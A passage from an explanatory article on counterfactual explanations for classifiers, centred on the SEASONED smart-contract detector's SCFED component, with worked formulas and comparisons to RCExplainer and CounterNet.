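# Self-counterfactual explanations: detectors that explain their own classifications

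## What a counterfactual explanation of a decision is

In a self-counterfactual explanation, a classifier explains its own decision by showing which part of the input the decision depends on, or how the input would have to differ for the decision to change. The term comes from *SEASONED* (2025), a preprint on detecting malicious smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Related designs exist for tables, images and text.

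Classifiers of this kind often serve as detectors. A detector decides whether an input belongs to a class of interest, such as malicious code or fraudulent payments. It usually computes a score and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold. Inputs that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary. A flag alone tells an analyst very little about why the input was flagged. The detector may have responded to a routine that steals funds, or to a compiler-generated pattern that happened to be common among the malicious programs in its training data. A counterfactual explanation narrows down the possible reasons by describing a change to the input that would move it across the boundary.

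### The nearest input with a different verdict

Most later work starts from the formulation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In its example, a bank denies a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the applicant learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The general form is that a model gave one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have given another score if those values had been different and everything else the same. The applicant can use such an explanation without knowing how the model works internally.

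An income of a million pounds would presumably have secured the loan too, but knowing this would not help her much. A useful counterfactual is close to the actual situation. This idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, for whom "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Freiesleben (2020) recalls in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that Lewis conceded closeness was the weak point of his account. Machine learning researchers replace it with a distance function, which makes closeness exact, but someone still has to choose the function.

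Write x for the input, f for the trained model, y′ for the output one wants to see and d for the distance. The counterfactual x′ is the solution of

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term, weighted by λ, penalizes missing the desired output, and d penalizes moving away from the original input. In practice, one solves for x′ with a modest λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. Unlike in training, the model's weights stay fixed and only the input x′ changes.

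For example, a detector with two features, a and b, might compute the score 2a + b − 4 and flag any input that scores above zero. The input (3, 1) scores 3, so the detector flags it. Suppose the target score is zero and d is the squared straight-line distance. With λ = 1, the search returns (2, 0.5), which scores 0.5 and is still flagged. With λ = 10, it returns roughly (1.82, 0.41), which scores about 0.06. As λ grows, the result approaches (1.8, 0.4), which scores exactly zero and is not flagged. This is the point on the boundary 2a + b = 4 nearest to (3, 1), about 1.34 away along a line perpendicular to the boundary.

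A different distance gives a different explanation. Wachter and colleagues recommend Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes in each feature after dividing each change by the amount that feature typically varies in the data. If a and b vary equally, the smallest change now leaves b alone and lowers a from 3 to 1.5. This changes one feature instead of two and is easier to put into words. If b varies more than twice as much as a, the smallest change leaves a alone and lowers b to −2. But if b is a count, such as the number of calls a program makes, it cannot be negative. If both features are counts, a program cannot have the values 1.8 and 0.4 either, and the nearest unflagged point with whole numbers is (2, 0).

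Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. With plain straight-line distance, the search assigned race values such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the data allow only 0 and 1. Once they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4. The weighted Manhattan distance gave usable answers. For example, one student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34 instead of 39. For the two Black students in the example, the counterfactual changed race as well as exam score, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not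 show that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the facts on which the decision depends. The same caution applies to a detector's explanation, since a routine that it leaves out may still have mattered.

Under the current standard definition, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change after which the model gives the desired output. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) sets this strict condition beside the weighted form. The definition yields two separate tests. Validity is whether the change alters the decision, which anyone who can run the model can check. Minimality is whether the change is no larger than it needs to be, which is much harder to establish. The paper surveys results showing that finding the smallest change is computationally hard for ensembles of models and for most single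 models, with decision trees among the exceptions. It also proves that in some settings even a near-optimal answer is hard to compute. Explanations called "minimal" are often just small, because most working methods are heuristics that find a valid change but cannot guarantee the smallest one.

### Altering and deleting

The counterfactuals described so far are new inputs with new values. The term also covers explanations that remove something from the original input. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish the two by their wording. The first kind has the form "If it were the case that E, the decision would have been different", where E contains values that the input lacks. The second has the form "If it were not the case that E, the decision would have been different", where E is part of the input.

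Amgoud and Cooper's running example shows that a decision can have one kind of explanation without the other. A classifier chooses an outing for a friend from the temperature and her favourite activity. It always chooses the beach on hot days, so on a hot day the decision would have been different without the heat, whatever the temperature had been instead. On a freezing day, it sends a friend who likes reading to the cinema. Altering the temperature to hot would change this decision, but the absence of the cold, the taste for reading, or both does not guarantee a different outing. She would still go to the cinema if the day were mild, if she liked climbing instead, or if the day were mild and she liked skiing. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing explainers work by altering facts. They think people would generally prefer explanations based on absence where they exist, since one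 short statement covers every possible replacement.

Deleting makes most sense for inputs whose parts can be absent, such as the words of a document or the edges of a graph. The closest forerunner that Wachter and colleagues found in machine learning was a 2013 method by David Martens and Foster Provost, which removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling them as adult content. *SEASONED* also deletes parts of its input. It represents a contract as a graph, and its component SCFED, which both classifies and explains, assigns every edge either to a factual subgraph (S), which it presents as the evidence, or to a remainder (R). The paper calls R the "counterfactual subgraph". This name can mislead, because R is the original contract with pieces missing and need not resemble any contract a programmer would write.

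Deletion is harder in a table. A loan application with the income field blank is different from an application by someone with no income, so whoever deletes the income must choose a value to replace it, and the result depends on that choice. Deletion is also suited only to explaining flagged programs, where the detector has presumably responded to something present. When a program passes, the change that would reverse the verdict is usually an addition, which deletion cannot find.

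### Necessity and sufficiency

Deleting parts of an input x can show whether a part S is sufficient or necessary for the detector's decision. S is sufficient if the detector makes the same decision on S alone as on x, and necessary if the decision changes when S is deleted. Work on graph detectors uses "sufficient" in this sense, for a part that preserves the original decision, whereas Amgoud and Cooper use it for new values that are enough to produce a different decision.

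Suppose a program contains a lot of harmless code and two malicious routines, A and B, either of which can empty a victim's account. The detector works properly and flags any program that contains at least one of the routines.

| Part of the program | Verdict on the part alone | Verdict once the part is gone | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine A | flagged | flagged | yes | no |
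| Routine B | flagged | flagged | yes | no |
| A and B together | flagged | not flagged | yes | yes |
| Harmless code | not flagged | flagged | no | no |

Each routine is sufficient for the verdict, and neither is necessary. An analyst who only deletes one piece at a time would conclude that neither A nor B makes a difference, and could not explain a correct verdict. An analyst who looks only for a sufficient part might stop at A and never learn of B. The pattern reverses if the attack needs A to borrow money and B to manipulate a price, and the detector flags only the combination. Each routine is then necessary but not sufficient.

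One remedy is to assess sets of features together. *SEASONED*'s factual subgraph is one such set, and *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) evaluates subsets specifically to catch interactions. Another remedy is to use a broader definition of cause. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) borrows the distinction between a but-for cause, whose change alone would alter the outcome, and an actual cause, whose change would alter the outcome under some setting of the other features. Routine A is not a but-for cause, because B is still present when A is removed, but it is an actual cause, because the verdict depends on A when B is absent.

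Their illustration is a model with three on-off features that outputs yes when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. With all three on, the sum is 0.6. Switching off x₁ lowers it to 0.2, so x₁ is necessary, but x₁ alone gives only 0.4, so it is not sufficient. Switching off x₂ leaves 0.5, so the output is still yes. Like the two routines, x₂ and x₃ can substitute for each other, because x₁ plus either one reaches 0.5.

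Mothilal and colleagues use a stricter version of sufficiency, in which the part must fix the outcome whatever values the other features take. A part that is sufficient on its own can fail this test. For example, a routine that moves funds may look malicious in isolation but not when the program also checks that only the owner can call it. Artelt and colleagues connect the strict version with "even if" explanations, which here would say that the detector would have flagged the program even if everything else about it had been different. Such clear-cut cases are rare in practice, so Mothilal and colleagues measure both sufficiency and necessity by degree, as the share of settings in which they hold. Researchers on graph detectors similarly report a probability of sufficiency (PS) and a probability of necessity (PN) over many inputs. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in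 Between)* (2024) concludes that explanations built for only one of the two properties are often incomplete and can miss important features, as the program with two routines illustrates.

### Importance scores, adversarial examples and causal claims

The most familiar way to explain a classifier is to give each feature an importance score or, for an image, to highlight the pixels that counted most. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, produce such scores. In the detector with the score 2a + b − 4, the input (3, 1) gets 6 points from a and 1 from b, so a scoring method would correctly rank a far ahead of b. But the ranking doesn't show that lowering a to 1.5 would have been enough to change the decision.

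Mothilal and colleagues tested how well high feature scores agree with necessity and sufficiency on three standard datasets about income and credit. To test necessity, they searched for counterfactuals that changed only a given feature, and to test sufficiency, they searched for ones that changed everything except that feature. The top-ranked features from LIME and SHAP often failed both tests. On two of the datasets, changing the features outside the top three yielded more counterfactuals than changing any of the top three. They then examined a model that predicts hospital admission from more than 200 features. The features that ranked highest depended heavily on the method: the patient's chief complaint for LIME, demographic features for SHAP, and triage measurements for the counterfactual method DiCE.

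Adversarial examples are more closely related to counterfactual explanations. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker also wants a nearby point on the other side of the boundary, and Freiesleben notes that a single optimisation problem yields both. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and derived limits on how far apart their solutions can otherwise be. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally the same but differ in the meaning of what changes. An extra £15,000 of income means something to a reader, unlike a faint shift in thousands of pixels.

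Researchers disagree about how to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Freiesleben's main test is whether the altered input is misclassified, though he also considers how strictly it must be the closest possible input. In his example, a loan applicant could be told that she would have got the credit with €5,000 more salary and one loan fewer, which is a counterfactual explanation. If she got the credit by claiming two more pets than she has, although nothing about her had changed, that would be an adversarial example. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) relies instead on the size of the change, following the older definition of an attack as an imperceptible perturbation. Freiesleben's test seems better for malicious code, because an attacker can visibly change a program by padding it with idle instructions, and it will do the same harm as before. But to apply the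 test, someone has to know whether the altered program is still malicious, and the detector cannot establish this because its own judgement is in doubt.

This is why the literature adds plausibility to validity and closeness. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that the search for an image counterfactual can become an adversarial attack, producing a valid and close result that doesn't show which features would really have to change. Wachter and colleagues had already noted that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to describe a possible world as a close one. For the two-feature detector, the point (1.8, 0.4) is informative if inputs like it are in fact harmless; otherwise, it shows how to evade the detector. The audience also matters, because a rejected borrower has a fair claim to advice on how to get a different result, while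 someone who writes a malicious contract does not.

A counterfactual explanation describes what a decision depends on and makes no claim about causes in the world. Wachter and colleagues compare it to explaining a person's belief. If a woman trusts a stranger because he is a Capricorn, "had he been a Leo, she would not have trusted him" is a true account of her belief, but it is not evidence for astrology. Likewise, "without this call the detector would have passed the program" describes what the detector depends on. Showing that the call takes anyone's money requires separate evidence. Artelt and colleagues call the standard definition non-causal because it lets each feature change independently, even where changing one would in reality change others. Other research includes a causal model when one is available.

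### What "self" adds

Explanations most often come from a post hoc explainer, a separate method applied to a classifier after training. Examples are LIME, SHAP and the search of Wachter and colleagues. Because the explainer doesn't change the classifier, one can add it to a system already in use and later replace it with a better one without reducing accuracy. However, the explainer may describe the classifier badly.

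A model can instead learn to predict and explain together, as SCFED does. One training process adjusts both the verdict and the explanation, with penalties for explanations that are too large or that fail to support the verdict, and the model outputs both for each input. *SEASONED* argues that using explanations in training can make the detector more robust and less dependent on labelled examples, whereas a post hoc explainer cannot improve the detector because it is added after training. The argument is sound for explainers added after training, but it does not show that the detector has to output the explanation itself. *Counterfactual Training* generates counterfactuals while a model is still learning, reuses some of them as adversarial examples, and credits this with better robustness. Any such benefit depends on using the explanations in training, and a joint design is one way to do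 that.

In the third arrangement, a language model labels a text and is then prompted to rewrite the text so that the model would label it differently. The same weights produce the label and the rewrite, so this is as much a self-explanation as SCFED's. The connection between the two is looser, though, because unless the model has been trained for this purpose, nothing ensures that the rewrite reflects how the model classifies.

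"Self" refers only to where an explanation comes from, so a self-explanation can still be inaccurate. A counterfactual can at least be checked directly in all three arrangements, by giving the altered or reduced input back to the model and seeing whether the verdict changes.

SCFED makes its cuts inside a graph neural network, a model that classifies graphs by passing information along their edges. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes the general scheme. A graph consists of nodes, which might stand for the instructions of a program, and edges, which might stand for the flow of data between them. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing it. In each layer, a node gathers its neighbours' lists, combines them (for instance by adding them up) and updates its own list with the result. After one layer, a node's list reflects its immediate neighbours,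 and after two layers it also reflects their neighbours. A readout step then pools the lists of all nodes into one list for the whole graph, from which a final layer computes the score. Because information travels only along edges, removing an edge blocks one route, and the network can still process what is left as a graph.

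## How a graph-based detector separates its evidence from the rest

*SEASONED* detects adversarial exploiter contracts, which are programs that attackers deploy on a blockchain to exploit weaknesses in other people's contracts. The attacker calls the program's entry function, and the program then calls the victim contract and collects the money. Using a contract lets the attacker carry out a long series of steps in a single transaction. In the Harvest Finance attack, one of the paper's examples, these steps included repeated token swaps and flash loans. A borrower has to repay a flash loan within the same transaction, so in practice a program has to handle it.

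Most attacks depend on at least one contract that the attacker deploys beforehand. For this reason, *LookAhead Preventing DeFi Attacks via Unveiling Adversarial Contracts*, which describes an earlier detector, proposes looking for adversarial contracts instead of transactions. Monitoring public transactions also misses attacks that are sent privately. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation*, consider searching potential victims for vulnerabilities less cost-effective because the potential victims are so diverse.

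Programmers usually write contracts in a language such as Solidity. A compiler turns this source code into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) executes. The blockchain needs only the bytecode. Honest developers may publish their source code so that users can check it, but attackers have good reason not to. *SEASONED* and the detector of Liu and colleagues therefore use only the bytecode.

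Defenders can often get the bytecode before the contract is on the blockchain. To deploy a contract, its creator sends a transaction with an empty recipient field and the bytecode as its data. *SEASONED* scans the pool of pending transactions for such deployments, whereas the method in *Skyeye Detecting Imminent Attacks via Analyzing Adversarial Smart Contracts* (2024) starts after deployment. But an attacker who can send the attack privately can presumably deploy the contract privately too. The scan would then miss the contract, and the detector could examine it only after deployment.

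### From bytecode to a graph

EVM instructions pass numbers to one another through a stack. Each instruction takes its inputs from the top of the stack and puts its result back there. The paper illustrates this with six instructions that add three numbers and jump to the address given by their sum, which is 0xE0 in hexadecimal, or 224 in decimal.

| Instruction | Stack afterwards (top on the right) | With named variables |
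|---|---|---|
| PUSH 0x80 | 0x80 | V1 = 0x80 |
| PUSH 0x40 | 0x80, 0x40 | V2 = 0x40 |
| ADD | 0xC0 | V3 = ADD V1 V2 |
| PUSH 0x20 | 0xC0, 0x20 | V4 = 0x20 |
| ADD | 0xE0 | V5 = ADD V3 V4 |
| JUMP | empty | JUMP V5 |

The bytecode doesn't state which numbers each ADD combines, so anyone reading it has to keep track of the stack. *SEASONED* uses an existing tool, Vandal, to rewrite the program with named variables, each of which receives a value only once. The last column of the table shows the result. The second ADD now visibly depends on the first, because it uses V3. (The paper prints 0x70 for V1 in this version, which must be a slip.)

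*SEASONED* then builds a "semantic relation graph". Each node is an instruction, and each edge is one of three relations between instructions. A data edge connects an instruction that produces a value to one that uses it. The example has six nodes and five data edges. Two constants connect to the first ADD, the first ADD and the third constant connect to the second ADD, and the second ADD connects to the JUMP.

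A control edge represents a possible jump. It connects a JUMP, or its conditional version JUMPI, to the JUMPDEST instruction where the program would continue. In the example, the JUMP would have a control edge to a JUMPDEST at address 0xE0. If the condition of a JUMPI fails, the program continues with the next instruction, which need not be a JUMPDEST. Read literally, the paper's definition provides no edge for this case, even though the paper uses such a pair of instructions to explain why order matters.

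An effect edge connects instructions that write to and read from the same place in memory or in the contract's permanent storage. In the paper's example, taken from a contract that attacked the lending service Inverse Finance, one instruction writes the value 0x80 to memory slot 0x40, and a later one reads that slot into a variable. No variable passes directly from the first to the second, so a data edge would not connect them, but reversing their order could change the value the second one reads.

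To keep the nodes simple, *SEASONED* labels each one only with its type of operation. It labels every constant CONST, whatever its value, and removes instructions that only rearrange the stack. The detector therefore cannot distinguish two programs that differ only in a fixed address. Its explanation can point to a constant, but an analyst has to look up its value in the bytecode. Even with these simplifications, most exploiter contracts produce graphs with thousands of nodes.

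### Scoring the edges

SCFED, the component that classifies and explains, sorts every edge of this graph into the factual subgraph S or the remainder R. It first runs a graph neural network, the encoder, on the whole graph. The encoder has two layers and uses separate weights for control, data and effect edges, so it can process information differently depending on the type of edge that carries it. It produces an embedding for each node, a list of eight numbers that reflects the instruction and its surroundings up to two edges away.

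SCFED then averages the embeddings of an edge's two endpoints and passes the average to a small neural network, which returns a single score w. The higher w is, the more likely the edge is to end up in S. Each score therefore depends on a small neighbourhood, and a long attack path can appear in S only if many separate scores along it are high.

Averaging also discards information. If the endpoints have the embeddings (1, 3) and (3, 1), their average is (2, 2), the same as if both were (2, 2). The average also doesn't show which way the edge points or whether it is a control, data or effect edge, except where the node embeddings already reflect this. *SEASONED* bases its edge selection partly on *Adversarial Graph Augmentation to Improve Graph Contrastive Learning* (Suresh, Li and colleagues, 2021), which instead places the two embeddings end to end and so keeps them distinct. Suresh, Li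 and colleagues trained one network to delete edges and another to produce embeddings that still matched the original graph, so that the second would learn to ignore redundant information. SCFED uses a similar method for a different purpose, and keeps the deleted edges as a second graph.

### Random selection that can still be trained

SCFED could select an edge by tossing a coin weighted according to w. But training a neural network requires knowing how a tiny change in each number would affect the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. A tiny change in w usually doesn't change the outcome of the toss, so it provides no information about how to adjust w.

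The standard remedy is to draw a random number δ between 0 and 1 separately and combine it with w in a smooth formula:

p = sigmoid((log δ − log(1 − δ) + w) / τ)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with sigmoid(0) = 0.5. For a given δ, p rises smoothly as w rises. The edge goes into S if p exceeds a threshold ρ, which the paper sets to 0.5, and into R otherwise. The constant τ controls how close p tends to be to 0 or 1. Suppose w = 1 and τ = 1. If δ = 0.4, then p is about 0.64 and the edge goes into S. If δ = 0.2, then p is about 0.40 and the edge goes into R. Lowering τ to 0.1 would raise the first value of p to over 0.99 but not change either assignment.

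At a threshold of 0.5, an edge goes into S with probability sigmoid(w). This is because the edge goes in exactly when log δ − log(1 − δ) + w is positive, which means δ is greater than 1 − sigmoid(w), and δ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An edge with w = 2 goes into S about 88% of the time, one with w = 0 half the time, and one with w = −2 about 12% of the time. The paper describes the draw as "Bernoulli" with probability w, but the probability must be sigmoid(w), because w can be negative or greater than 1.

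The paper doesn't specify whether the program replaces the threshold with something smoother during training. Although p changes smoothly with w, the threshold puts each edge entirely in either S or R, so without a smoother replacement the network cannot learn from the scores of S and R which edges to choose. One common solution is to keep all the edges and scale the information passing along each one by p. The paper also doesn't specify whether the detector continues to draw random numbers after training. If it does, two runs on the same contract can produce different explanations, and even different verdicts in borderline cases. Setting δ to 0.5 would remove the randomness, since an edge would then go into S whenever w was positive.

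The cut divides the graph's edges, so a node can appear in both S and R. In the six-instruction example, S might contain the edge between the two ADDs and the edge from the second ADD to the JUMP, while R contains the three edges from the constants. Both ADDs then appear in S and in R. R can even contain an instruction that is central to an attack, as long as it has one of that instruction's edges, though it lacks the connections that are in S.

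### Three scores and a verdict

SCFED runs the same encoder on S and R as separate graphs and pools the node embeddings of each into a graph embedding. A final layer turns these into two scores between 0 and 1, P_S and P_R, which estimate how likely S and R are to be malicious. The verdict comes from a third score, which SCFED computes by averaging the embeddings of S and the whole graph G and applying the same final layer to the average.

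The whole graph, including the parts in R, therefore contributes directly to the verdict. Because the final layer is linear up to the sigmoid, averaging the embeddings is the same as averaging the two scores before the sigmoid. Suppose the whole graph alone would score 0.9 and S alone would score 0.4. Before the sigmoid, these scores are about 2.20 and −0.41. Their average is about 0.90, which the sigmoid converts to a final score of about 0.71. The detector would flag this contract even though S, the supposed evidence, looks harmless alone.

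P_S can also differ from the score that the complete detector would give S if an analyst submitted it as a new contract graph, because the detector would divide S again and average S with its own factual subgraph. A claim that S "alone" receives the original verdict can therefore refer to either calculation, and the two may disagree in borderline cases.

### The counterfactual loss

Training has to make the division between S and R meaningful, and SCFED uses a counterfactual loss for this. With y = 1 for a malicious contract and y = 0 for a benign one, the loss is

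L_CF = (1 − y) · log(1 + P_S + P_R) − y · log((1 + P_S − P_R) / 2)

For a malicious contract, only the second part of the loss remains. It is zero when P_S is 1 and P_R is 0, and it grows as the two scores approach each other. If P_S is 0.9 and P_R is 0.2, the loss is −log(0.85), or about 0.16. If both scores are 0.9, it is −log(0.5), or about 0.69.

The second case arises when S contains only one of the two routines in the earlier example, where each can carry out the attack alone. Moving the other routine into S lowers P_R and therefore the counterfactual loss, so this loss pushes S to include every part that would be enough on its own for a malicious verdict.

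However, the loss for malicious contracts depends only on the difference between the two scores. In the following table, a part is flagged if its score exceeds 0.5.

| P_S | P_R | Loss | S alone | R alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.16 | flagged | not flagged |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.32 | flagged | not flagged |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.32 | not flagged | not flagged |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.32 | flagged | flagged |
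| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 | flagged | flagged |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 | not flagged | not flagged |

Three of these cases have a loss of 0.32, but only one meets both requirements. A loss guarantees both only when it is below −log(0.75), or about 0.29. The difference P_S − P_R then exceeds 0.5, so P_S must be above 0.5 and P_R below it. Above that loss, the value alone doesn't show whether S is sufficient or whether removing it changes the verdict.

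For a benign contract, the loss is log(1 + P_S + P_R), which is lowest when both scores are zero. With both at 0.1 it is about 0.18, and with both at 0.9 it is about 1.03. Training therefore pushes the detector to treat both parts as harmless, so removing S should not change the verdict. SCFED still outputs a factual subgraph for contracts it classifies as benign, but that subgraph is not a counterfactual explanation, and this loss does not make it the reason for the verdict.

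The loss also uses the true label y instead of the detector's own prediction. If the detector misclassifies a malicious contract as benign during training, the loss still pushes S towards a malicious score. It therefore trains SCFED to find evidence for the correct answer, whereas a counterfactual explanation concerns the answer the model actually gave. The two answers are the same whenever the detector is right, so the difference matters most to an analyst investigating a mistake.

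### The sparsity loss

The counterfactual loss has an easy but useless solution, which is to put the whole graph into S. An accurate detector would give S a high score, and with no edges left in R there would be little to make R look malicious. SCFED therefore needs a reason to keep S small. It adds a sparsity loss, the sum of the absolute values of all the edge scores:

L_SP = |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

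According to the paper, this makes most of the scores small and so leaves fewer edges in S. The selection formula doesn't imply fewer edges, because at a threshold of 0.5 an edge with w = 0 still has an even chance of going into S. The sum is smallest when every w is zero, and S would then contain about 1,000 edges in a graph with 2,000.

An edge is reliably excluded from S only if its w is strongly negative. An edge with w = −4 goes into S less than 2% of the time, but it adds 4 to the loss, the same as an edge with w = 4, which almost always goes in. The printed loss therefore discourages firm decisions in both directions. For edges that barely affect the other losses, w would drift towards zero, and about half of these edges would end up in S. Penalizing sigmoid(w) instead would have the intended effect, because sigmoid(w) is the probability of selection and approaches zero only as w becomes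 very negative.

In *SEASONED*'s experiments, removing the sparsity loss raised the average size of S from 646.9 to 1,150.6, so the loss did shrink explanations. The printed formula could have had this effect if most edges would otherwise have had high positive scores. Pulling those scores towards zero would have made S smaller, though only down to about half the graph. *SEASONED* is a preprint, and its code may differ from the printed formulas. The code may have converted w into a probability before applying the penalty, or scaled it in some other way.

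The complete objective adds the losses together:

L = L_CL + 0.5 · L_CF + 0.5 · L_MI + 0.1 · L_SP

L_CL is the ordinary classification loss for the final verdict, and L_MI penalizes information that the embeddings of S and G share. For a malicious contract with a final score of 0.8, L_CL is about 0.22. With P_S = 0.9 and P_R = 0.2, the counterfactual loss adds about 0.08. If P_R rises to 0.9, it adds about 0.35, which is more than L_CL.

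The weight of 0.1 on the sparsity loss seems too large if the loss is a sum over edges. If a graph has 2,000 edges with scores that average 0.5 in absolute value, the sum is 1,000, and the sparsity loss adds 100 to the total. The classification and counterfactual losses would be negligible by comparison, and training would do little except push the scores towards zero. Dividing the sum by the number of edges would reduce the contribution to 0.05, which is more proportionate to the other losses.

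The paper is also inconsistent about this weight. It lists 0.1 as the setting for all experiments and reports an average explanation size of 646.9 for the full system. But in a separate test of different weights, it reports that explanations stay below 650 when the weight is at least 0.5, and gives 0.1 as an example of a weight that makes them too large. Anyone reproducing the explanations would have to find out which weight was used.

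### The same requirements for a finished detector

SCFED's two main requirements, that the detector should give the same verdict on S and no longer give it on R, can be imposed without training the detector and the explainer together. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, had already built them into a post hoc explainer, RCExplainer. It trains a small network that takes the embeddings of each edge's endpoints from the detector's last graph layer and returns a probability M that the edge belongs in the explanation. S consists of the edges with M above 0.5.

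RCExplainer avoids a hard cut during training by running the detector on two complete copies of the graph, one with each edge weighted by M and the other by 1 − M. Both copies change smoothly as M changes. An additional penalty pushes every M towards 0 or 1, so the copies come to resemble S and the remainder. The sparsity penalty is a sum, as in SCFED, but it sums probabilities, so reducing it does remove edges from S.

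The two methods also define a change of verdict differently. RCExplainer uses the detector's decision boundaries rather than using its scores directly. The detectors it handles divide the space of graph embeddings into regions with flat boundaries, and every graph within a region gets the same verdict. Bajaj and colleagues look for large regions that contain many training graphs, because an explanation based on boundaries shared by many graphs is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. For the original graph G, they then require S to lie on G's side of every boundary around its region, and the remainder to lie on the opposite side of at least one.

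For a single boundary, let B be a number that is positive on one side and negative on the other. The loss for S is sigmoid(−B(G) · B(S)), and the loss for the remainder R is sigmoid(B(G) · B(R)). If B is 2 for the original graph G and 1.5 for S, the loss for S is about 0.05. The loss for R is about 0.12 if R has crossed the boundary to −1, and about 0.88 if it is still on the original side at 1. With several boundaries, RCExplainer uses the average loss for S and the smallest loss for R.

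Bajaj and colleagues tested whether the regions helped by building a version without them, which trained the edge chooser only to raise the detector's confidence on S and lower it on the remainder. They compared the versions on two collections of molecules and one of artificial graphs, measuring how much the detector's confidence fell when they removed the explanation. Removing the full method's explanations caused larger drops. Those explanations also changed less when the researchers added random noise to the graphs, at least on the artificial graphs and one of the molecule collections.

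SCFED's counterfactual loss is closer to the simpler version because it works directly with scores. The comparison suggests that SCFED might also benefit from using regions, but this would be difficult during joint training. The boundaries move whenever the detector's weights change, so SCFED would have to find the regions again each time.

Joint training does not seem to take much longer than adding an explainer afterwards. *SEASONED* reports 1,122 seconds of training for its own system, 715 for the same type of encoder without explanations, and between 1,115 and 1,249 for four post hoc explainers, which did not include RCExplainer. But SCFED explains only its own classifications. An organization that adopted it would have to replace its existing detector, and would still not learn why that detector had flagged a contract.

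The more important difference is that RCExplainer can reduce its loss only by choosing different edges, because the detector's response to any given set of edges is fixed. SCFED can also change that response during training. This may help, since its encoder is trained on incomplete graphs throughout, while an ordinary detector may have been trained only on complete ones and may give unpredictable results when edges are missing.

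But it also gives SCFED another way to lower P_R. If one of the two attack routines in the earlier contract is in S and the other is in R, RCExplainer would have to add the second routine to the explanation to change the verdict on the remainder. SCFED could instead learn to give R a low score with the routine still in it. The classification loss would do little to prevent this, because it applies to the average of S and the whole graph, never to R alone. A low P_R therefore shows that SCFED treats the remainder as harmless, but an analyst would still have to check whether the remainder is actually harmless.

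## Classifiers that generate an altered input with a different verdict

SCFED explains a verdict by splitting up the original input, so its explanations contain only material from that input. Other self-explaining classifiers generate a complete second input, with some values changed, that should get a different verdict. Most of them handle tables or images, which are less suited to having parts deleted. Wachter and colleagues' method also produces altered inputs, but it runs a new search for every decision.

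### Training a generator with the classifier

*CounterNet* (Guo, Nguyen and Yadav, 2021) combines three small networks for tabular data. An encoder compresses the input x into a short list of numbers, and a predictor turns this list into a score ŷ between 0 and 1. A generator uses the same list and the predictor's last internal values to produce an altered input x′. During training, the encoder and predictor also process x′ to give it a score, ŷ′.

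Training reduces three losses, each averaged over the data:

L₁ = (y − ŷ)²

L₂ = (ŷ − (1 − ŷ′))²

L₃ = (x − x′)²

L₁ penalizes wrong predictions, L₂ penalizes counterfactuals that don't get the opposite score, and L₃ penalizes large changes. If x scores 0.9, L₂ is zero when x′ scores 0.1 and 0.36 when x′ scores 0.7.

These losses conflict. When x′ is very close to x, the predictor can hardly give one a high score and the other a low score, so adjustments that reduce L₁ tend to increase L₂. L₂ and L₃ would also both be zero if every input scored 0.5 and the generator copied its input, and only L₁ rules out this useless solution.

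Guo and colleagues therefore update the network twice for each batch, first to reduce L₁ and then to reduce L₂ and L₃. As printed, both updates change all the weights, so the second can make a counterfactual valid by moving the decision boundary, just as SCFED can learn to give the remainder a low score.

The CounterNet paper compares its method with five post hoc methods on six datasets. At least 98.7% of CounterNet's counterfactuals were valid on every dataset. For Wachter's search, the figure was 75.8% on Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, and 100% on three others. Wachter's search took 1.4 seconds per counterfactual on Adult, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for CounterNet. CounterNet's accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of that of the same predictor trained alone.

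High validity was also possible without joint training. C-CHVAE, a post hoc method that keeps trying until it finds a valid counterfactual, reached 100% on five datasets, though only 61.5% on the sixth. CounterNet's changes were not always the smallest. Their size is usually measured by proximity, a distance for which lower is better. CounterNet's average proximity on Adult was 7.2, against 5.8 for Wachter's search. On HELOC, a dataset of credit reports, CounterNet did better, with 4.4 against 5.4.

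Many of the changes were also too small to be useful to a person. On a breast cancer dataset, CounterNet changed all 30 features. When Guo and colleagues undid the smallest changes, about eight remained, and 93.7% of the counterfactuals were still valid, compared with 69.9% for the best post hoc method.

### Reconstructing an input as another class

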